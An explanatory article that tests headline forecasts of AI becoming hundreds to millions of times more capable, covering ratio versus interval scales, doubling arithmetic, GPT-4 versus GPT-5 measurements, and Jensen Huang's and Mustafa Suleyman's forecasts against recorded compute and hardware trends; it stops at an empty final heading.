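# Forecasts that AI will become many times more capable: what they mean and how to test them

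## What "N times more capable" can mean

A capability multiple is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will be some number of times more capable, powerful or intelligent than a baseline by a certain date. Executives, investors, officials and commentators often make such claims, with numbers from the hundreds to the millions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has forecast a millionfold gain in ten years, and the investor David Sacks has forecast one by 2029. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, expects AI "10,000 times smarter than humans".

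None of the three forecasts can be right or wrong when stated that briefly, because a multiple has to be a multiple of some quantity. That quantity could be the speed of a chip, the computation used to train a model, the price of an answer, the length of job a model can finish, a test score, or the revenue of the companies that sell AI. These quantities have grown at very different rates. Between OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 and its release of GPT-5 in August 2025, one of them grew about threefold and another about sixtyfold. For some measures of the same progress, "N times" has no meaning.

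### Scales with a true zero

A two-kilogram bag of flour is twice as heavy as a one-kilogram bag, whether both are weighed in kilograms or pounds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as an object at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. The ratio between the same two temperatures changes with the scale. It is 2 in Celsius, 1.63 in Fahrenheit (140 and 86 degrees), and 1.10 in Kelvin (about 333 and 303), which starts from a true zero.

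The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished these kinds of scale in 1946. Kilograms, metres, seconds and kelvins belong to ratio scales. Multiplying every value on a ratio scale by a positive constant loses no information (multiplying by 2.54 turns inches into centimetres). Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which adding a constant also loses no information, as in °F = °C × 9/5 + 32. Multiplication leaves the ratio of two values unchanged, since ax/ay = x/y. Adding a constant changes the ratio, since (ax + b)/(ay + b) depends on b, so a claim of "N times" needs a ratio scale.

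Differences on an interval scale can be meaningfully compared as ratios. A warming of 10 degrees Celsius is twice a warming of 5, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 9), because the added constant cancels out of a difference. In a passage that Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations* reproduces, Stevens points out that one period of time can be double another, even though one calendar date cannot be twice another (the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000). A two-hour job is twice as long as a one-hour job, so ratios are meaningful when AI is measured by the length of the jobs it can do.

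Rankings have even less structure. The Mohs scale orders minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the gaps and ratios between its numbers have no physical meaning. The same is true of leaderboard positions, so ranking first rather than tenth doesn't mean a model is ten times as good.

Percentage scores can mislead when they are used to say how many times more capable a model is. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for AI systems, and its score is usually the percentage that a model solved. Zero per cent means none, so scores can be compared as ratios, but the 100% ceiling limits how large those ratios can be. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, so no later model can score more than 1.34 times as much, however good it is. The ratio also depends on whether successes or failures are counted.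 A model that moves from 90% to 99% has 1.1 times as many successes and one tenth as many failures, and a company can truthfully publicise whichever figure it prefers.

### Inputs, outputs and effects

Even on a sound ratio scale, a multiple can refer to inputs, outputs or effects. Inputs are the money, chips and, above all, training compute that developers put into a model. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) used to train it. Outputs are what the finished model delivers, such as test scores, the length of the tasks it completes, or the price of its answers. Effects are the resulting changes in the world, such as the hours of work that AI takes over or the revenue of the firms that sell it. Forecasters easily switch between the three because inputs are the easiest to count, but most listeners care most about effects.

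Two sets of measurements show that inputs and outputs are only loosely linked. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, publishes a measure of output called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has compared time horizons from METR's original set of tasks with its own estimates of training compute.

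OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Yet its time horizon was about eight times as long (42 minutes against 5.4). Conversely, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, but Grok 4's time horizon was if anything shorter (110 minutes against 137, with wide and overlapping margins of error). The compute figures for both models are rough, but even at the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 would have taken two and a half times as much.

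Better outputs don't dependably lead to larger effects either. If a company's staff spend nearly all their time on jobs of under an hour, a model whose time horizon doubles from four hours to eight may bring the company little beyond better reliability on those jobs. A price cut, however, can bring AI into work where it used to cost too much, even if its abilities don't improve. Revenue also depends on competition, regulation and habit. A forecast that compute will rise a thousandfold therefore implies no particular forecast of revenue, and a forecaster who goes from one to the other should give a separate argument for each step.

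### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

N = 2^(t/d).

*Monday's Musings*, a column from the technology advisory firm Constellation Research, sets out a "Ray's Law", according to which AI capabilities double every seven months, and derives from it an increase of 1,500% in two years. But two years contain 24/7, or about 3.43, doublings, and 2^3.43 is about 10.8, an increase of roughly 980%. An increase of 1,500% is a factor of 16, or four doublings, which would take 28 months. For six years, the column gives an increase of "10,0000%", which has a stray digit or comma. The formula gives a factor of 2^(72/7), or about 1,250, which is an increase of about 125,000%, so the intended figure was probably 100,000%. A figure of 10,000% would be too low by a factor of about twelve.

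These slips matter less than the law's failure to specify which quantity doubles. METR reported the same seven-month doubling time in March 2025 for the time horizons of frontier models, the best in existence at a given date. If the law comes from that report, it covers only the length of tasks, mostly in software and research, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which is much narrower than "AI capabilities".

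The same formula can be used in reverse to find the growth rate a forecast implies. A forecast of N times in y years implies a yearly factor of N^(1/y) and a doubling time of y divided by the base-2 logarithm of N. Two forecasts of "a million times" can therefore imply very different growth rates if they cover different periods. A millionfold gain over ten years means growth of almost exactly 4 times a year, or a doubling every six months. Over four years, it means growth of about 32 times a year, or a doubling every ten or eleven weeks.

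Long forecasts are also very sensitive to d. A doubling time of six months gives about 1,050,000 times in ten years, while seven months gives about 145,000 times, roughly a seventh as much. Researchers can easily disagree by a month even about past doubling times, as the next comparison shows.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-4 and GPT-5 make a good test pair because researchers have measured both in many ways and their releases were 877 days (2.4 years) apart. Neither is still at the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5 in a later edition.

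OpenAI's *GPT-4* lists a price of $30 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $60 per million that it writes. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI releases GPT-4* gave the same prices at the model's launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5* lists $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Both listings also give the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Multiple | Source |
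|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (estimates) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3 | Epoch AI |
| Price per million tokens written | $60 | $10 | 6 times cheaper | OpenAI |
| Price per million tokens read | $30 | $1.25 | 24 times cheaper | OpenAI |
| 50% time horizon, original task suite | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | about 26 | METR |
| Context window | 8,192 tokens | 400,000 tokens | about 49 | OpenAI |
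| 50% time horizon, task suite of January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | about 61 | METR |
| ECI | 125.8 | 150.0 | none | Epoch AI |

The two rows for time horizon compare the same two models on the same quantity. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different testing software. The estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the multiple between them more than doubled. METR considers the new suite an improvement, though it thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The implied doubling time is 188 days on the old suite and 148 on the new one.

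Sampling error adds further uncertainty. METR's intervals on the new suite run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Dividing opposite ends of these intervals gives ratios from 17 to 300. Errors that large in opposite directions are unlikely, but the uncertainty is too great to quote "61 times" to two digits without a caveat.

The ECI row has no multiple because the index is an interval scale. Dividing GPT-5's score of 150.0 by GPT-4's 125.8 gives 1.19, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 19% more capable. Epoch AI's guide to the index calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves". Its methodology uses a linear mapping that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI could equally have chosen 30 and 50, in which case GPT-4 would score 25.8 and the ratio would be 1.94. With 5 and 25, GPT-4 would score 0.8 and GPT-5 would be "31 times more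 capable" on the same test results. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 24.2 points under all three choices.

With care, that gap can be converted into a change in METR's time horizon, which does have a zero. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 24.2 points is 4.8 doublings, or a factor of about 29, which is close to the factor of 26 from METR's original suite. This factor still describes only task length, and it is estimated from an index. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

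The price row in the table is in some ways the hardest to interpret, because it gives the price per token rather than the price per job. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so a job may take many more tokens than it took with GPT-4. A better measure is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across six benchmarks and various levels of performance, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, and because the fastest drops are recent, Epoch AI doubts they will all last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a separate estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost of passing two sets of mathematics problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500 and 3.23 a year on AIME 2024. So even within mathematics, how many times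 cheaper AI has become depends heavily on which problems it is solving.

If a single figure is needed to compare the two models, 61 is probably the most defensible, because it measures what they can do on a scale with a true zero. But it applies only to software and research tasks at a 50% success rate, and a slightly different selection of tasks gave 26.

### Speeds of progress

Every multiple in the table is a level multiple, a ratio between two states of AI. A rate multiple is a ratio between two speeds of progress, as in "AI is improving twice as fast as before". The two are easy to confuse in a headline, but different rules apply to them.

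Rates of improvement on the ECI can be compared as ratios, even though the scores themselves cannot. The ECI is an interval scale, which preserves differences between scores, and a rate is a difference in points divided by time. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best score at each date and found that the slope changed in April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

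The finding also depends on how the analyst divides the data. In Epoch AI's later edition, which separates models by type instead of by date, reasoning models advance by 14 points a year and other models by 6, a ratio of 2.3. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, reasoning models followed a trend roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

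Doubling the rate of progress affects the level of capability differently depending on whether growth is linear or exponential, but it doesn't make AI twice as capable in either case. If growth is linear, as on the ECI, a year at double speed adds twice as many points. If growth is exponential, double speed halves the doubling time, which squares the factor by which the level grows over any given period. METR's long-run doubling time for time horizons is 196.5 days, which means they grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At twice that speed, the yearly factor would be 13. METR's trend since 2024 alone is slightly faster than that, with a doubling every 88.6 days and a yearly factor of about 17.

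### What a testable claim has to state

Most of the problems described so far arise because forecasters leave out information they could have given in one more sentence. A third party can check a capability multiple if the forecast includes five pieces of information.

1. The quantity, with its unit. "Capability" is not a quantity. "The 50% time horizon, in minutes" is.
2. The baseline system and its date. On METR's newer suite GPT-5's time horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, but only 3.6 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than six months before GPT-5. "Compared with today's AI" leaves that choice open. Even a model's name can be ambiguous: Epoch AI scores the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 125.8 and the version of June 2023 at 121.9.
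3. The target date. Without one there is no yearly factor, and the forecast can never fail.
4. The conditions: the success rate, how much the model may spend, and which tools it may use. Seemingly minor conditions can move the result. When METR ran the same tasks through its old and its new testing software, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. Run-to-run noise accounts for part of this, but METR did find a significant difference in scores for GPT-4o.
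5. The source that will settle the matter, including its version. The choice between METR's two suites is worth a factor of 2.4 for the pair above.

If Ray's Law is about task length, a testable version might be that by 7 August 2027, two years after GPT-5's release, at least one model on public sale will have a 50% time horizon of at least 38 hours on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. That is 10.8 times GPT-5's 214 minutes.

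METR's current task suite can't precisely measure a horizon of 38 hours. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR is working on harder tasks, which will mean another version of the measure and may shift the numbers again. A careful forecaster would therefore say in advance whether a later version counts or the forecast lapses if the chosen version can no longer measure progress.

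## Jensen Huang's millionfold in ten years: the speed of hardware

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which companies train and run AI models. These graphics processing units (GPUs) carry out many simple calculations at once. On 22 February 2023, Huang told investors that new hardware, software and models had made language-model processing "a million times faster" over the previous decade. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) also records his hope to "accelerate AI by another million x" over the following ten years through new chips, links between chips, algorithms and models.

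This forecast is more specific than most. It has a start date and a ten-year term, and if Huang's claim about the past is a guide, it refers to the speed of processing language models. But Huang didn't say which models or computers he was comparing. His only example was work that used to take a couple of months and now took about ten days, which is about six times faster. Models grew a great deal over the decade, so the example may be consistent with a millionfold speedup, but nobody could use it to check that figure.

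### From processing speed to "AI"

The next day, PC Gamer ran the headline *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*. In the article, it qualified the claim with "in AI processing terms at least" and said it wasn't clear how one would measure such gains. On a faster chip, the same model gives the same answers sooner. Developers can use the speed to train a bigger model, but how much better that model will be depends on how capability grows with compute, which is the subject of Sam Altman's two rules.

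Huang himself soon dropped the reference to processing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI* quotes him at a summit in February 2024 on "advancing computing and advancing AI by one million times". In London in June 2025, he said simply that "AI has advanced 1 million times" in ten years. Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'* noted that he hadn't said whether he meant software or hardware, and guessed he meant hardware.

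Huang has also used the millionfold figure for other quantities and periods. In November 2024 he spoke at a supercomputing conference in Atlanta (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia’s SC24 special address hints at a new era in computing*, 2024). According to a machine transcript on UniScribe, he said the industry was scaling computing power fourfold a year, which would mean a millionfold increase in a decade. The arithmetic is right (4^10 is 1,048,576), but an industry can also raise its computing power by buying more chips, even if the chips get no faster. In the same address, NVIDIA reported, Huang said the company had cut the cost of computing a millionfold since 2006, when it introduced its CUDA programming platform. Over those 18 years, that works out to a factor of about 2.15 a year.

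Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang* (2024) summarises a podcast from earlier that month in which Huang expected performance to double or triple every year for a decade. That compounds to an increase of between 1,024 and 59,049 times. The podcast and conference figures agree if the conference's fourfold annual rate includes the use of ever larger groups of chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the number of chips in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Multiplying that by 2.5, the midpoint of Huang's podcast range, gives 4.

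According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*, the host of an interview with Huang at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology said that demand for AI computing rises fourfold a year, or a millionfold in ten years. The host asked whether this would continue, and Huang gave no direct answer. ITdaily's *AI computing power grows exponentially according to Nvidia CEO* cites Tom's Hardware but attributes both figures to Huang rather than the host.

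### Where the past million came from

Nvidia has published a breakdown of part of the gain. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, a post on the company's blog, summarises a 2023 talk by its chief scientist, Bill Dally. Dally explained how a single GPU had become 1,000 times faster in a decade at inference, which means running a finished model. The gain is the product of four factors:

- 16 times from simpler number formats
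- 12.5 times from instructions that get more work done per command
- 2.5 times from better manufacturing
- 2 times from sparsity, a way of simplifying a model's weights (its learned numbers) so that the chip has less to calculate

Storing a number in fewer bits is much like rounding pi to 3.14. The number takes up less space and is easier to multiply, so a chip can process more numbers per second. Developers mostly trained models with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, then moved to 16 bits, and according to Pilz and colleagues now seem to be moving to 8. Some inference already uses 4 bits.

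Excluding the gains from number formats and sparsity, Dally's factors come to 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31. Pilz and colleagues cite a general trend of AI chips getting 1.38 times faster each year at 16 bits and 1.28 times faster at 32 bits, or about 25 and 12 times faster over ten years. So at fixed precision, chips became perhaps 10 to 30 times faster in a decade.

That is no faster than Moore's law, which Huang likes to use as a contrast. The law is usually stated as a doubling every two years, which makes 32 times in a decade. Huang's figure for its best days, 100 times in a decade, needs a doubling every 18 months. (Strictly, the law is about the number of transistors on a chip and not about performance, as The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on* points out.)

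The remaining factor of 1,000, beyond Dally's thousand, has to come from outside the single chip. If the number of chips per system had grown 1.6 times a year throughout the decade, that would contribute a factor of about 110. Faster links, better software and better algorithms would then have to supply the remaining factor of about nine. This split is rough because the 1.6 figure comes from 2019–2025, and growth was probably slower before that. Still, the million is believable as a comparison between the largest, best-programmed systems of 2013 and those of 2023, though no single chip became a million times faster.

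Huang's February 2024 argument blurred the distinction between making computers faster and adding more of them. He was responding to reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted to raise $5 to $7 trillion for chip factories. Huang answered that computers would become so much faster that the world would need fewer of them. His argument depends on the gain per computer, so gains from adding more chips don't count. By Nvidia's own figures, the gain per chip was a thousandfold, before any gains from software.

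### Gains that can be had only once

Critics mainly argue that much of the millionfold gain came from one-time changes, such as the move from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, special circuits for matrix multiplication, and sparsity. A reader who made this argument in a comment on Tom's Hardware's report of that speech expected a further gain of 10 or perhaps 100 times in the next decade.

The comment is anonymous, but Nvidia's chip specifications support it. The P100 chip of 2016 had a peak 16-bit speed of 19 trillion operations per second. Its successor, the V100, was the first with the special matrix circuits and reached 125 trillion, 6.6 times as much. The H200, which was current in early 2024, reaches 1,979 trillion, 16 times the V100's speed. The H200 figure appears to include a speedup from sparsity, and without it the gain is about eightfold. An eightfold gain over roughly six years is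 1.4 times a year, close to the general trend.

The gains from lowering precision will also run out. Nvidia's newest chips in February 2023 could already work with 8-bit numbers, so only three halvings remained before numbers reached a single bit. Together they would multiply speed by 8 if each halving doubles it, or by 64 if each quadruples it, as Dally's factor of 16 implies for the two halvings from 32 bits to 8. Both figures assume that models still work well with one-bit numbers. Combining the factor of 8 with another decade of the 16-bit trend (25 times) gives a gain of about 200 times per chip, somewhat more than the commenter expected but 5,000 times less than a million.

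Dally is more optimistic. He sees room for still simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better memory and communication circuits. Companies can also keep adding chips, but each round requires more money and electricity than the last.

### The forecast against the record

If AI processing speeds up fourfold a year, it should be about 190 times faster at the start of December 2026 than at the time of the call. Pilz and colleagues provide the best public data for testing this. They covered about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. The table extends their rates, and others they cite, over the period since the call and over ten years. Because the data end in March 2025, the later values are extrapolations.

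| Measure | Yearly factor | February 2023 to December 2026 | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's forecast | 4.0 | 190 | 1,050,000 |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4.2 | 220 | 1,700,000 |
| Leading company-owned systems, fastest precision available | 3.0 | 63 | 59,000 |
| Leading company-owned systems, 16-bit | 2.7 | 42 | 21,000 |
| All leading systems, 16-bit | 2.5 | 32 | 9,500 |
| Power needed by leading systems | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 |
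| Speed per chip in leading systems, 16-bit | 1.6 | 6 | 110 |

Only the total computation used in the largest training runs kept Huang's pace, at least up to 2024, when that series ends. Mustafa Suleyman bases his forecasts on this measure. It grew 4.2 times a year because the machines became 3.0 times faster each year and developers also made each run 1.4 times longer (3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2). Longer runs add computation without making the machines faster.

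The gap between Huang's rate and actual growth is even wider when we compare only the fastest known systems. In March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. It was over 50 times as fast as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. Fourfold growth each year would have made it about 5,000 times as fast. This comparison is a little unfair to Huang, because Summit was well above the trend line for its time.

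Electricity would limit another millionfold gain in raw speed. The computation leading systems perform per watt grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, or about 19 in a decade. (According to the podcast summary, Huang expects energy demand to fall by a factor of two to three annually.) Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, so if efficiency keeps growing by a factor of 1.34 a year, a system a million times faster would need about 16,000 gigawatts ten years later. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading system of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, and they already regard power as the main obstacle.

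Huang claimed in January 2025 that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system was 30 to 40 times faster at inference than its predecessor, the H100, TechSpot reported. That would beat the forecast, which required a gain of about 13 times by then. Peak speeds suggest a smaller gain. The B200, a GPU of the same generation, is listed at 20,000 trillion operations per second, about ten times the H200's figure, but the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and the H200 figure is for 16-bit numbers. If each halving of precision doubles the speed, the gain at equal precision is only about 2.5 times. King and Savov (2024) reported in *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026* that Nvidia would upgrade its AI chips every year. Each upgrade would have to be four times as fast as the last for chip speed alone to keep the forecast on track.

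### The case for the million

Huang never promised a millionfold gain from chips alone. His answer to critics, in an interview quoted by Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law*, is that Nvidia can design the chip, the system, the software libraries and the algorithms together. He gave a good reason for doing so on the 2023 call. If engineers speed up only half of a job, the whole job can never run more than twice as fast, however fast that half becomes. In general, speeding up a share p of the work by a factor s gives a total gain of

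1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

An overall gain of a million times therefore requires speeding up all but a millionth of the original running time. This supports Huang's case for working on everything at once, but it also shows how demanding the forecast is. On the same call, he mentioned speed-ups of 10, 20 and 50 times for whole applications.

Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress in inference, which often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. According to Pilz and colleagues, Nvidia's H20 has a seventh of the H100's peak arithmetic speed but runs models about as fast on some workloads.

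The forecast is easiest to defend if better algorithms and models count, as Huang's list of means implies they do. Leading systems improve 2.5 times a year, so software would have to contribute only another factor of 1.6 a year. On most of the benchmarks mentioned earlier, the price of matching a fixed level of performance has fallen faster than fourfold a year. Price is different from speed and also depends on competition, but if "accelerate AI by another million x" means getting the same quality of answer from far less time and money, Huang could well be right. That would still be a forecast about how little time and money AI needs to do what it already does, which is much less than "AI has advanced 1 million times" suggests.

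### A thousand times more computation

In May 2026, Huang gave another large multiple, this time for the computation that AI uses. In a conversation with the CNBC presenter Becky Quick, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, he said that agentic AI, which plans and uses tools to carry out a task, needs "like 1,000x more" computation than AI that only generates text or images. He multiplied this by 100 for growth in the number of people who want to use it, which gives a 100,000-fold increase in about two years. In her next question, Quick described the thousandfold increase as happening "over the last year" rather than over two years.

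These are rough figures for demand and don't measure how much better the results are. Heavier use also cancels out gains in speed. If a task takes 1,000 times more computation on hardware that is 1,000 times faster, the user waits as long as before.

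## Mustafa Suleyman's two thousandfold forecasts: training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI. In 2023 and again in 2026, he forecast a thousandfold increase, but in different quantities. The first forecast was about the size of the models that companies would train. The second was about "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as computing power, and which nobody can measure directly.

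### A thousand times larger in three years

Suleyman made the 2023 forecast in a podcast interview with Wiblin, *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours around the start of September 2023. He was then running a chatbot start-up called Inflection AI. When they discussed whether companies should let anyone download their models, Suleyman said he was worried about future models, not current ones, and that the future ones were close. He said companies would be training models "1,000x larger than they currently are" within three years.

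"Larger" could refer to a model's parameters (the learned numbers inside it) or to its training compute. A standard approximation links the two:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. To process one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the ones in use.

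Developers usually increase parameters and data together, so a model with a thousand times the compute would have about 32 times the parameters and 32 times the data. A model with a thousand times the parameters would need a million times the compute. Suleyman almost certainly meant compute. When Wiblin asked him about models with "100x the compute of GPT-4", he answered in terms of "total training FLOPS". Future Timeline later described the forecast as growth in "model training sizes", which could mean either compute or parameters.

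The natural baseline is GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The forecast is therefore about 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP by September 2026.

Some of Suleyman's other remarks in the interview are hard to reconcile with this. He said that Inflection, "with the compute that we have", would train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months, and that it would have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running by December. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. If all 22,000 chips had trained a single model for 18 months, they would have done about 4 × 10^26 operations, or 20 times GPT-4's total. Using 8-bit numbers might have doubled that. Inflection-2, which the company announced in November 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly half as much as GPT-4.

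His cost figures don't fit the forecast either. He said that a $10 billion training run was at least five years away, and that each generation of chips gives two to three times as many operations per dollar. After two generations, a dollar would buy 4 to 9 times as much computation, so a training run a thousand times larger would cost about 110 to 250 times as much. Sam Altman had said that spring that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. On that basis, the larger run would cost at least $11 billion, yet Suleyman expected it at least two years before he expected anyone to spend $10 billion on one.

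### Estimating compute that companies don't disclose

The leading companies now mostly keep N and D secret, so researchers often estimate compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the training run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. If a developer discloses too little for this, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. Such an estimate may be good enough for a list of very large models, but it can't be used as evidence that more compute leads to better scores, because it is based on that assumption.

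The published figures also cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI probably used more compute in total, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. A company's total compute use can therefore keep growing while its largest training run stays the same size.

Epoch AI's database covers only models that companies have announced publicly. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the highest training compute estimate in that database month by month and warns that recent values are uncertain and may change.

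### The 2023 forecast against the record

To increase a thousandfold in three years, training compute must grow tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 125 in three years, or between 64 and 216 across the interval. Suleyman's forecast required twice the usual annual growth rate, which compounds to an eightfold difference over three years.

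Training compute has, if anything, grown more slowly than the trend since GPT-4. As of September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's total, which means compute grew about 3.9 times a year between the two releases.

One reason is that OpenAI changed its approach. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. But many people found GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of February 2025, disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then put more effort into post-training, the further training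 a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It also predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training.

That seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the training run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. (The article also mentions 100,000 "server racks", which would hold 7.2 million GPUs, at 72 per rack of that type.) Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days.

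OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure, but these numbers give a rough estimate. A GPU of this generation peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Running 100,000 of them at 30% of the 16-bit peak for 90 days would total about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Running them at 40% of the 8-bit peak for 120 days would total about 2 × 10^27.

In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an unofficial analysis on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is within that range. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. The table compares all these figures with GPT-4's.

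| Model or projection | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, from chips and days | September 2026 | 6 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | 30 to 100 |
| Largest models of 2026, Nesov's estimate | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 62 |
| Three years at 5 times a year | September 2026 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 125 |
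| Suleyman's forecast | September 2026 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 1,000 |

The forecast almost certainly failed, by a factor of between 10 and 40. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* treats a much lower threshold as an open question. It asks about a run of 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and Suleyman's figure is 21 times that.

A secret run of the necessary size is very unlikely. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the whole site would need about 13 months to do 2.1 × 10^28 operations at 16 bits, or nearly 7 months at 8 bits. The run would have had to begin by about February 2026, with the site already at its present size and doing nothing else.

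Suleyman said that companies would be "training" such models, so a run that had only just started by September 2026 might count. Even then, the forecast would probably be wrong. Huang expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs. If the run lasts as long as Astra's and uses chips of the same generation, its training compute would be roughly 110 to 400 times GPT-4's.

Suleyman would probably have been right if he had meant effective compute. If algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, they contributed a factor of 27 over the three years. Multiplying that by Nesov's 62 gives about 1,700. In 2026 Suleyman did use effective compute, which makes a thousandfold increase much easier to reach.

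### Another thousandfold by the end of 2028

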